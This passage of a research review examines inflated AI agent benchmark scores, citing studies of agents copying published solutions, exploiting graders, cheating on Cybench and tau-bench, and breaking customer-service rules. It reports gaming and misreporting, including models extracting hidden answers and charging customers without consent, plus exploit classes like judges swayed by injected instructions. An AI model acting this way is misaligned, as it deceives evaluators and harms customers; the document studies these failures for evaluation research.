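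Shao and colleagues report five such gaps, from 0.447 to 1.00. These are the cases for which they had a comparison, so they don't give the average inflation on any benchmark. The smallest gap comes from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research questions. It is the difference between the average score of attempts that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average of the rest (0.403). The two groups may differ in other ways, so blocking access to the papers might lower scores by less than 0.447.

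The team's larger audit covered 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. A judging model, GPT-5.5, read selected evidence and had to cite the event, file or grader record behind each finding. It found misleading credit in 331 of 494 passing attempts on Frontier Science (67.0%), mostly because agents found the source paper and copied its solution, and in 24 of 36 AutoLab attempts (66.7%). No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%. For five of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers had preselected suspicious trajectories, so those rates don't represent the whole benchmark. Five groups of trajectories had no positive findings, but four of these came from internal test suites, and several of the researchers work at Tencent, so outsiders would have trouble checking the best results.

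On 53 Frontier Science attempts that people had labelled by hand, the judging model caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations, a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. In the other three attempts, the tested model had answered from memory without tools, which the audit is not designed to detect. The judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms, so the Frontier Science count is more likely too low than too high. But 12 genuine derivations are a small sample, and the judge, GPT-5.5, was assessing some of its own attempts.

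### Flaws that an agent could use

Shao and colleagues examined attempts after the fact, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for weaknesses before any model took the test. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark and build a program that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

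BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and WebArena. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, though it still passed every task in one part of that benchmark.

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
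- The reference answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader runs code or commands that the agent supplied.
- A judging model can be swayed by instructions inside the work it is judging.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions it does not need.

The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to how wrong a score could be, because most of them affected either one task or every task. The most serious were shared environments and misplaced trust in results, which let the same shortcut work across a whole benchmark.

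A second coding agent tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues then put the four more secure designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

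Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, patching the code cannot separate them, and the benchmark needs a redesign. The zeros are encouraging, but they mean only that one automated attacker found nothing more.

### Shortcuts in published scores

BenchJack's near-perfect scores don't show that any published score is wrong, because Wang and colleagues built it to get points without doing the work that evaluators normally ask a model to do. To show that a shortcut inflated a published score, someone has to find the shortcut in the attempts that produced that score.

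In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) distinguish possible leaks from confirmed ones. They audited nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. For each, they checked whether solutions could have been in the model's training data, whether the agent could have looked them up during the test and whether the evaluation software could have leaked them. They could not rule out any of these 27 possibilities, partly because they did not treat missing records as evidence that no leak had occurred. They confirmed leaks in only four configurations, all caused by the evaluation software.

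Agents have looked up the answers in documented cases. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed that the model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to a report that Wang and colleagues cite, the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, although the model might have solved some of the problems unaided. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding that 18–25% of Claude Opus models' passes on SWE-bench Pro relied on project histories.

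For many published scores, nobody outside the developer can tell whether the model took shortcuts. Kouremetis and colleagues read the technical documents of seven developers. Four of the developers evaluate their models' cybersecurity skills, but none of the four reports checking the results for cheating. Anthropic, for instance, reported near-100% success for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and called the benchmark saturated. In its document for the next model, Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from the software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to cybersecurity.

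### How often agents cheat unprompted

Kouremetis and colleagues therefore ran Cybench themselves. In each challenge, the agent has to find a secret string called the "flag" by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or by analysing a program or code. The challenges come from past competitions, and many competitors have published their solutions. The researchers gave 22 models from seven developers the same tools, including web search. Each model attempted 23 medium-difficulty challenges three times, with different instructions each time. A judging model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the records of these attempts for two kinds of cheating: searching for a published solution, and hunting for the flag in the test's own files and infrastructure.

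The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard version told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe version listed the prohibited actions, said that the evaluation was monitored and warned of automatic failure.

| Instructions | Attempts with any cheating | Pass rate | Passes with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
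| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and the one that didn't, DeepSeek-R1, passed nothing. Kouremetis and colleagues call the last column the *solve rate* and argue that evaluators should always report it. They conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times.

That conclusion needs care, because a model that looks up an answer may also be able to find it honestly. At baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only 8 of them cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as inflation of 2.4 times. Under the standard instructions it passed 20, all cleanly. The change is far larger than the four or so tasks by which they estimate that two runs can differ by chance. GPT-5.4, the source of the "five times", went from 2 clean passes to 9. For these models the baseline solve rate badly understated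 what they could do. Grok 4.20 was different. It passed 5 challenges at baseline and 4 under the severe instructions, and each time it had cheated on three of them. (Its run under the standard instructions failed and is left out of the table.)

Earlier estimates were much lower. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old evaluation records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found successful cheating in 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, 0.1–0.2% on SWE-bench Verified (depending on the type of cheating), and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Another study that Kouremetis and colleagues cite found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts, or 3.4%.

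Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues also count failed attempts to cheat. CAISI, too, saw many more attempts than successes. But the gap remains for cheated passes alone. These made up 15.4% of all baseline attempts and 37.1% of baseline passes in the new study, compared with 0.3% and 3.4% in CAISI's. Newer models, ready access to web search and the method of counting probably explain some of this gap. Kouremetis and colleagues treat a search as cheating if the query names the challenge or the competition, even when nobody has confirmed that it turned up a solution. In Shao and colleagues' terms, such a search shows that the agent tried to use an exposure, but not that it gained credit from it. The 37.1% may therefore overstate how many passes depended on cheating, while Hamin and Edelman present CAISI's figures as lower bounds.

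The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports rates in between. Every model it checked tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and The Decoder gives the range as 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's tasks state their scope and rules, so its rates are most comparable to the table rows in which agents were told not to cheat. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found that more capable models cheat more or less often. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no undetected cheating in its published results, but its reviewers could have missed some.

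### One model, three time horizons

When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, one result changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was treated. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

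GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption, if the result is to measure the intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without the shortcut |
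| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these attempts as on the others |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have succeeded without the shortcut |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of one length. It passes three honestly, fails three honestly and takes a shortcut in four. Its success rate is 30% if the shortcuts count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. If the shortcuts had been closed, its success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. Discarding them gives a fair estimate only if the model doesn't choose shortcuts for the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding also loses data. It left METR with no results for GPT-5.6 Sol on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

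The right way to score shortcuts depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants working software should count them as failures, because it didn't get what it asked for. Someone estimating how dangerous a model could be has reason to worry about that rule, since Claude Opus 4.8's results on Cybench show how much it can understate what a model can do without shortcuts. Counting shortcuts as successes is hard to defend for either purpose, except as an upper limit. The best remedy is to close the shortcut, state the scoring rule and run the tasks again.

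METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Skill, disobedience or an unclear instruction

People disagree about how to score a shortcut partly because they disagree about what it shows about the agent. It may show a different skill from the one the task was written to test. Extracting hidden source code, for example, takes some ability, but counting it as a success credits the agent with the wrong skill. An evaluator of hacking ability might want to record that skill separately, especially since some agents have reached systems outside the test.

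A shortcut may also show that the agent disregarded what it knew the evaluators wanted. Establishing this requires evidence of how the agent understood the task. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven cases under the severe instructions in which a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and go ahead anyway. But such reasoning was often absent, and when AISI questioned models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

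Often, though, the instructions may be at fault. The baseline agents on Cybench had a search tool and no rule against using it, and 161 of the 167 attempts with cheating involved web search. A person in the same position might well search too. AISI adds that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood. METR thinks the wording of tasks affects how often models cheat.

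The standard instructions are the best test of this explanation because they state a rule without adding a threat. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 65.2% of attempts at baseline and in 8.7% once it had the rule, as one would expect if it had not known that searching was forbidden. The severe instructions are less informative, since the threat of failure might deter a model that had understood all along. Qwen3 Coder Next cheated in 17.4% of attempts under all three versions, which unclear instructions cannot explain, although that is only four tasks each time. Clear rules did less to prevent the other kind of cheating, which involves the test's own infrastructure. The number of these attempts rose from 15 at baseline to 29 under the standard instructions and was 20 under the severe ones.

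Some of the disagreement comes from the word "cheating". AISI uses it for actions that are outside a task's scope or against its rules. Hamin and Edelman use it when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. The copied sorting network would count as cheating under the second definition but not the first. The second definition is more useful for interpreting a score, because a copied network is no evidence that the agent can discover one, whatever it understood about the rules. But the agent's understanding of the rules matters a great deal in deciding whether to trust it with other work.

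### Leaked answers and recognised tests

An agent's trajectory records any search for a solution, but it may not show that the agent remembered the solution from training. This is usually called *contamination*, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the model's training data. Writing new tasks protects against contamination, but CAISI points out that an agent with internet access may still find solutions to tasks newer than the model. Even a "clean" pass on Cybench may reflect contamination, because the challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and their published solutions could have been in the training data.

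When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Verified, it found that they remembered some of the problems. Yang and colleagues tried to measure whether such memory gives an advantage. They matched benchmark problems with ordinary bug fixes outside SWE-bench that came from the same projects and were similar in date and size. They gave two models, without tools, the project's name and a description of the bug, and asked them to name up to three files that the developers might have changed. If a model remembers the benchmark, it should do better on its problems than on the others.

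After the researchers removed pairs in which a description revealed the file, 100 pairs remained. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the comparison problems, with a 95% interval for the gap of −3 to +23 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64% and 57%, with an interval of −7 to +21. The results are compatible with either a large advantage on the benchmark problems or none. The comparison problems are public too, so the models may have seen both sets in training, which could hide an effect of memory. Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce lines of the real fixes, but could not show that their scoring method reliably detected such lines, so they drew no conclusion from that test.

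A model may also recognise that it is being tested and follow rules more strictly, try harder or hold back. Its score would correctly record what it did in the test, but would be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and none of the three time horizons adjusts for this. METR also warns that if future models show less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. The lowest rate of cheating on Cybench, 8.5%, may likewise be a poor guide to how models behave when unobserved, since the severe instructions told them that evaluators were watching.

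## Tasks completed by breaking rules

An agent can complete a task without taking a shortcut and still break rules along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for cases where the agent reaches the correct end state but violates the required procedure, for example by skipping a check or giving the customer false information.

One case comes from tau-bench's airline tasks. A customer named James Taylor wanted to swap a one-stop flight from Las Vegas to Houston for a nonstop one, which entitled him to a refund. The agent, running on the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, offered to put the refund on a travel certificate, and he chose that. The booking system rejected the certificate because certificates can't be used when changing a reservation. The agent then sent the $414 to his gift card without asking him, although the policy requires the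 customer's explicit confirmation. The agent got full marks because the flights, refund amount and card in the final database matched the benchmark's expected result.

Taylor's case differs from a false pass, in which the agent would have left the old flights in place and passed anyway, and from reward hacking, in which it would have tampered with the grader to raise its score. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent was aiming at the score, and a more accurate check of the final database would not have caught the fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a further problem, *false success*, in which the agent fails a task but tells the customer that it has finished. The grader already gives such an attempt zero, but the customer is still misinformed.

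### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues designed Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find corrupt successes. It first sorts everything the agent does into three kinds of action. The agent *reads* when it looks something up, *writes* when it changes the database and *communicates* when it sends the customer a message. A judging model then makes four consistency checks:

- *Policy compliance* compares the agent's actions with the policy. Taylor's agent failed here by moving money without confirmation.
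- *Policy faithfulness* compares what the agent told the customer about the rules with the rules themselves. Offering the certificate was a failure of this kind.
- *Data faithfulness* compares the facts in the agent's messages with what its tools returned. In another case, the agent told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00.
- *Execution consistency* compares what the agent claimed to do with what it did, such as promising a transfer and never making it.

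Two more conditions concern the service: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six conditions gets a 1 or a 0, and the gate multiplies them by the benchmark's own verdict:

gated success = success × *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄ × *c*₅ × *c*₆

A single zero makes the whole product zero. Taylor's case has a success of 1 and a gated success of 0.

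Cao and colleagues ran three models on tau-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 simulated the customers. GPT-5 was the judge and was given the policy, the expected result and the full transcript.

| Model | Shop: score | Shop: gated | Share of passes corrupt | Airline: score | Airline: gated | Share of passes corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
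| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes were therefore corrupt by this measure. The gate also reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi on the shop tasks but did not change the airline ranking. Kimi's failures mostly involved misstating or breaking the policy, while Mistral often invented prices and flight details or made arithmetic errors.

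### How far to trust the 27–78%

Adding a condition to the gate can lower a score but never raise it. If an agent meets each of the six conditions in 95% of attempts, and the failures are independent, it meets all six in 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, of attempts, so 26.5% of its successes would count as corrupt. GPT-5's result was almost exactly the same. On the shop tasks, its rates for the six conditions averaged 94%, and the lowest was 83%, for policy faithfulness.

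The figure still holds if customers need all six things, since about a quarter of the customers whose tasks GPT-5 completed didn't get them all. But it depends on how many kinds of fault the evaluator counts, so joint scores with different lists of conditions can't be compared. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of web agents, has a similar joint measure that credits only tasks completed with every policy respected. That measure averaged 18.2% when one policy applied and 7.1% when five or more did.

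Multiplication explains much less of Mistral's result. On the airline tasks, Mistral complied with the policy in only 36% of attempts and reported data accurately in 45%, so either condition alone would have disqualified most attempts. On the shop tasks, Kimi did better than Mistral on five of the six conditions and worse only in answering direct questions, so the reversed ranking doesn't depend on one debatable condition.

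The judge, GPT-5, is a further source of error. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that it had flagged and confirmed 124 as corrupt. Leaving out the seven false alarms would lower the airline rates by only two to four points. But they checked only flagged cases, which doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three models being judged, and it could have missed more violations in its own attempts, even though its false alarms were about equally common for all three. For the shop tasks, where the ranking changed, the researchers relied on an automatic comparison of actions and on a random sample of 150 judgements, of which they confirmed 134.

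Other evidence shows that judging models can miss many violations. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a model judge 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of them, but agreed with the benchmark's grader in only 56.2%. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy document did not help. A stronger model passed six without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. Im's judges gave an overall verdict, whereas Cao and colleagues asked about each condition separately and supplied the expected result, which should make judging easier. The true rate of corruption could still be higher than they report.

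A different problem is that some of the "corrupt successes" were not successes. Raj Sanchez asked an agent to cancel his flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent opened three of his five reservations, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one he meant, and transferred him to a human with the wrong booking in the notes. The policy ruled out cancelling the real trip, so the agent passed because it had left the database unchanged. This is a false pass by the standard used earlier for the agent that does nothing, because nobody dealt with the customer's request. In another case, Mistral's agent promised to upgrade three passengers to business class for far less than the upgrade would have cost, and the conversation ended before the agent had changed anything.

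The simulator partly caused some cases. In one, a customer who had been refused a cancellation agreed to buy a new ticket, but her confirming message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. If it had, the grader would have failed it for changing the database, even though the policy allowed the purchase.

Neither kind of case counts as good service, so rejecting both at the gate may be right. But a better grader or simulator would fix the problem in Sanchez's case, while Taylor's requires a check on the agent's conduct. The 27–78% range includes both kinds, so it overstates corrupt success in the strict sense.

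### Counting violations and weighing them

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool built largely at Microsoft Research that checks many more rules. AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, then calls the model again to compare the trajectory with them. For one airline conversation, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may output and 36 about the order of its steps. If an agent had a 99% chance of keeping each of 104 rules, independently of the others, it would keep all of them in only 35% of attempts.

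AgentPex found at least one rule violation in 48 of the 58 tau2-bench trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score. Of the 723 violations AgentPex recorded for Claude, including those in failed attempts, 449 were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. This formatting error may matter to the software that handles the messages, but it doesn't change what the customer receives.

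Sharma and colleagues describe a customer called Sophia, who had seven flight reservations and wanted to cancel the ones that clashed. The agent cancelled the right two, and the total refund of $5,005 was correct. AgentPex scored the attempt 85 out of 100. It flagged the combined messages and a remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. It also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations, a step from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task. The step is a sensible precaution, since a tool call can fail silently, but skipping it does not necessarily break a rule.

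The overall scores can also hide the violations that matter most. OpenAI's o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, and it had the highest average AgentPex score of the three models tested (62.9, against 57.6 for Claude). But it was the only one that changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity. It did this seven times, which most companies would consider worse than hundreds of badly formatted messages.

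Breaking a rule matters morally when it costs someone money, takes away a choice that was theirs or misleads them about something they rely on. One of Mistral's customers, Omar Rossi, agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the agent charged his gift card $209. The attempt still passed because the database was as expected. Rules that guard against such harms matter even when breaking them hurts nobody. For example, skipping an identity check does no damage if the caller is genuine, but the check is there to stop impostors.

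What the agent could know also matters, though more for deciding what to fix than for judging how bad the result is. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study actions that look proper but break company policy because the agent cannot see the relevant facts. The remedy is to supply those facts or have another system check the action. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examines agents that understand a constraint but break it to do better on a performance target. More information would not help with these violations. Taylor's agent is harder to classify because it had been given the policy but may not have treated a change of payment method as needing new consent.

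At present, the evaluator often decides by default how much each rule counts. AgentPex caps its overall score at the lowest score in a "critical" group, which includes compliance with output rules but not with rules about the order of steps. In Sophia's case, four minor style faults set the cap. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that developers need a clearer way to separate mandatory instructions from advice.

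The company that deploys the agent clearly has the authority to set its own message formats and decide which cases its staff should handle. It has less authority over rules that protect other people. If an airline deleted the confirmation rule from its policy, an agent that charged Rossi $209 would comply with the policy, but he would still not have agreed to the price. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends leaving rules whose meaning is contested or value-laden to human review, since no automatic check can settle them. That review should take customers' interests into account, because the company's policy may serve the company at their expense.

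### Part of the task, or a separate result

Cao and colleagues treat rule-keeping as part of the task and argue that some violations should disqualify an attempt, however well the rest of it went. There is a good case for this, because the policy is among the agent's instructions. A clerk who moved customers' money without permission would be at fault even if the totals were correct.

The alternative is to report rule-keeping alongside success. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, evaluates the process separately from the outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly treats reliability as a set of properties, including consistency and robustness, that a single accuracy figure doesn't capture. With separate figures, a developer can tell whether an agent with a gated score of 30% is unable to change bookings or changes them perfectly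 but misquotes the policy, which would need a different fix. The gate also penalises a misquoted baggage allowance as heavily as an unauthorised charge, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

Separate averages for task success and rule-keeping don't show how often an agent achieves both in the same task. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks and keeps the rules in 60%, it could be doing both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a paper on web agents, therefore defines three measures: the share of tasks completed, the share in which the agent complied with policy, and the share in which it did both.

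Reporting all three removes most of the practical disagreement, but evaluators still have to choose which rules to include in the joint figure. A reasonable test is whether a breach changes what the agent has done for the customer. A charge or refund made without permission is unauthorised, so the definition of success should include a confirmation rule. Evaluators can leave out a rule against subjective comments and report breaches of it separately. By this test, an airline deciding whether to install the agent should not count Taylor's $414 refund as a success, though it is still fair evidence that the model can find a nonstop flight and change a booking.

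### Whether safety benchmarks fill the gap

A company that wants a separate score for conduct might turn to existing agent safety benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that many report safety without measuring whether the agent was also useful, so an agent that refuses everything can do well. They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10, where identical rankings would score 1 and four random rankings would average 0.25.

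The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which found similarly weak agreement, also examined whether the safety scores reflect general capability. It covered up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, and measured capability by combining scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. This combined score had a correlation of 0.60 with success on 40 of tau2-bench's shop tasks. After removing the part of each ranking that the knowledge score could predict, the audit found correlations between the safety scores and task success ranging from −0.23 to +0.19, none of them statistically significant. With about 20 models, though, the study could reliably detect only correlations of around 0.62 or more, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

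AgentHarm had the clearest evidence of measuring something besides knowledge. After the same adjustment, its safety score correlated at 0.72, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97, with a separate test that uses "jailbreak" prompts to disguise forbidden requests. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports using AgentHarm to measure that behaviour, but not safety in general.

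Even on AgentHarm, an agent that tries to do harm but lacks the skill to succeed can look as safe as one that refuses, because the benchmark scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score in the 18-model comparison and the second-lowest GPQA score. Its overall AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused more often than the other models or failed more often.

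R-Judge has a different weakness. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of records of unsafe agent behaviour that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 0.527, the score is 0.690, higher than those of five of the 21 real models. The empty agent's 38% on tau-bench reflects the same kind of fault.

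The link between safety and capability depends on which models are tested as well as on the metric. In another test, models could blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among the original 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave less safely (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour), but across 40 models the correlation was only −0.16. The audit calls its analyses exploratory because it ran each model once and planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

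These safety benchmarks test whether a model recognises danger, resists instructions hidden in its data or refuses harmful requests, so even with better statistics they would not test for corrupt success. Rossi's request was harmless and nobody was attacking the agent, but it overcharged him. A safety score might still predict such conduct, but the audit could not show whether it does, because it measured task success with tau2-bench's own grader and did not check for broken rules. To find out, someone would need to run the safety benchmarks and a procedural check on the same large group of models. Until then, a company has to look for broken rules in the same attempts that produced the success score.

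## How scores depend on repetition, harness and budget

Whoever runs a benchmark decides how many attempts the agent gets at each task, which harness the model runs in and how large the agent's budget is. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models. A score therefore measures a system under particular conditions, and two scores are comparable only if their conditions match.

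### Repeated attempts

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two measures deal with this. pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent passes a given task with probability *p*, and its attempts at that task are independent, then

pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = average over tasks of *p*ᵏ

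Evaluators estimate pass^k and pass@k by running each task several times. Suppose an agent passes a task in three of five attempts. There are ten ways to pick two of those attempts. Three of the ten pairs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10. Only one pair contains two failures, so the other nine contain at least one pass and the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10.

When Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 four attempts at each tau-bench shop task, its average success rate was 79%. It solved 58% of the tasks on all four attempts (pass^4) and 92% on at least one (pass@4). If its chance of success had been 79% on every task, pass^4 would have been 0.79⁴, or 39%, and pass@4 would have been 1 − 0.21⁴, or 99.8%.

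| | Passed all four times | Passed one to three times | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on the shop tasks | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| Same 79% chance on every task | 39% | 61% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If it had a 79% chance on every one of the roughly 115 tasks, it would have left less than one unsolved after four attempts, on average, but it left about nine. Some of those nine may have been impossible, because tau-bench has included tasks that no agent could pass. Four attempts are also too few to sort the tasks exactly, since an agent with an 80% chance on a task will pass it four times in a row 41% of the time.

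The two measures can also separate agents that look alike on one of them. On the airline tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each solved 62% of the tasks at least once. Kimi solved 28% of them all four times and Mistral only 18%. (When Cao and colleagues also required the agents to follow procedure, no model had a pass^4 above 24% in either domain.)

Whether pass^*k* (every one of *k* attempts succeeds) or pass@*k* (at least one does) matters more depends on what happens after a failure, although people often treat the first as accurate and the second as inflated. Suppose two agents each succeed 79% of the time. The first always fails the same 21% of tasks, so its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 79%. The second has a 79% chance on every task. A company with 1,000 similar requests can expect about 790 successes from either. If it can identify the kinds of request that the first agent fails,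 it can send those to staff. It can't do that with the second agent, which could fail on any request, but it can run that agent again if something reveals which attempts failed. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try four times and keep the patch that passes, but the chance that another attempt would have succeeded is little help to an airline customer whose refund has already gone to the wrong card.

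Time horizons also depend on the chosen success rate. METR counted cheating differently in each of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, but used a 50% success rate for all of them. A user who needs more reliable results has to assign shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is four hours and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. Its odds are 1 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 90% horizon is about 27 minutes, and its 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. Now suppose a second model has the same 50% horizon, but its odds improve by a factor of only about 1.4 each time a task gets half as long. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so at an 80% success rate the first model can handle tasks four times as long. A 50% horizon also doesn't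 show whether a model has an even chance on every four-hour task or always solves half of them and never solves the other half.

### Reliability as a property

Researchers at Princeton University set out to measure dependability separately from the success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they adapt four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency*: the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
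- *Robustness*: its success rate holds up when a tool fails, the data arrive in another format or the user rewords the request.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- *Safety*: it seldom breaks constraints, and does little damage when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 assistant tasks and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the models' output, but results still varied between attempts.

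Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and reformatted data well, but rewording the request hurt many of them more, though it should be easier to handle.

Predictability improved unevenly. Newer models are better *calibrated*, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. On tau-bench they have also generally become better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, but on GAIA they have not. An agent that reports 70% confidence in everything and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which results to check.

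The consistency results need more caution. The study scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task. The value is 1 if the agent always passes, 0 if it passes half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. A model that improves from one success in ten to four in ten on a hard task sees its consistency on that task drop from 0.64 to 0.04. Some of the gap between rising accuracy and flat reliability could come from this. So could the finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. For most purposes pass^*k* is the better summary, because it gives no credit for dependable failure.

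The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also think that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything, but without review, each failure reaches a customer or a database.

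### The same model in different harnesses

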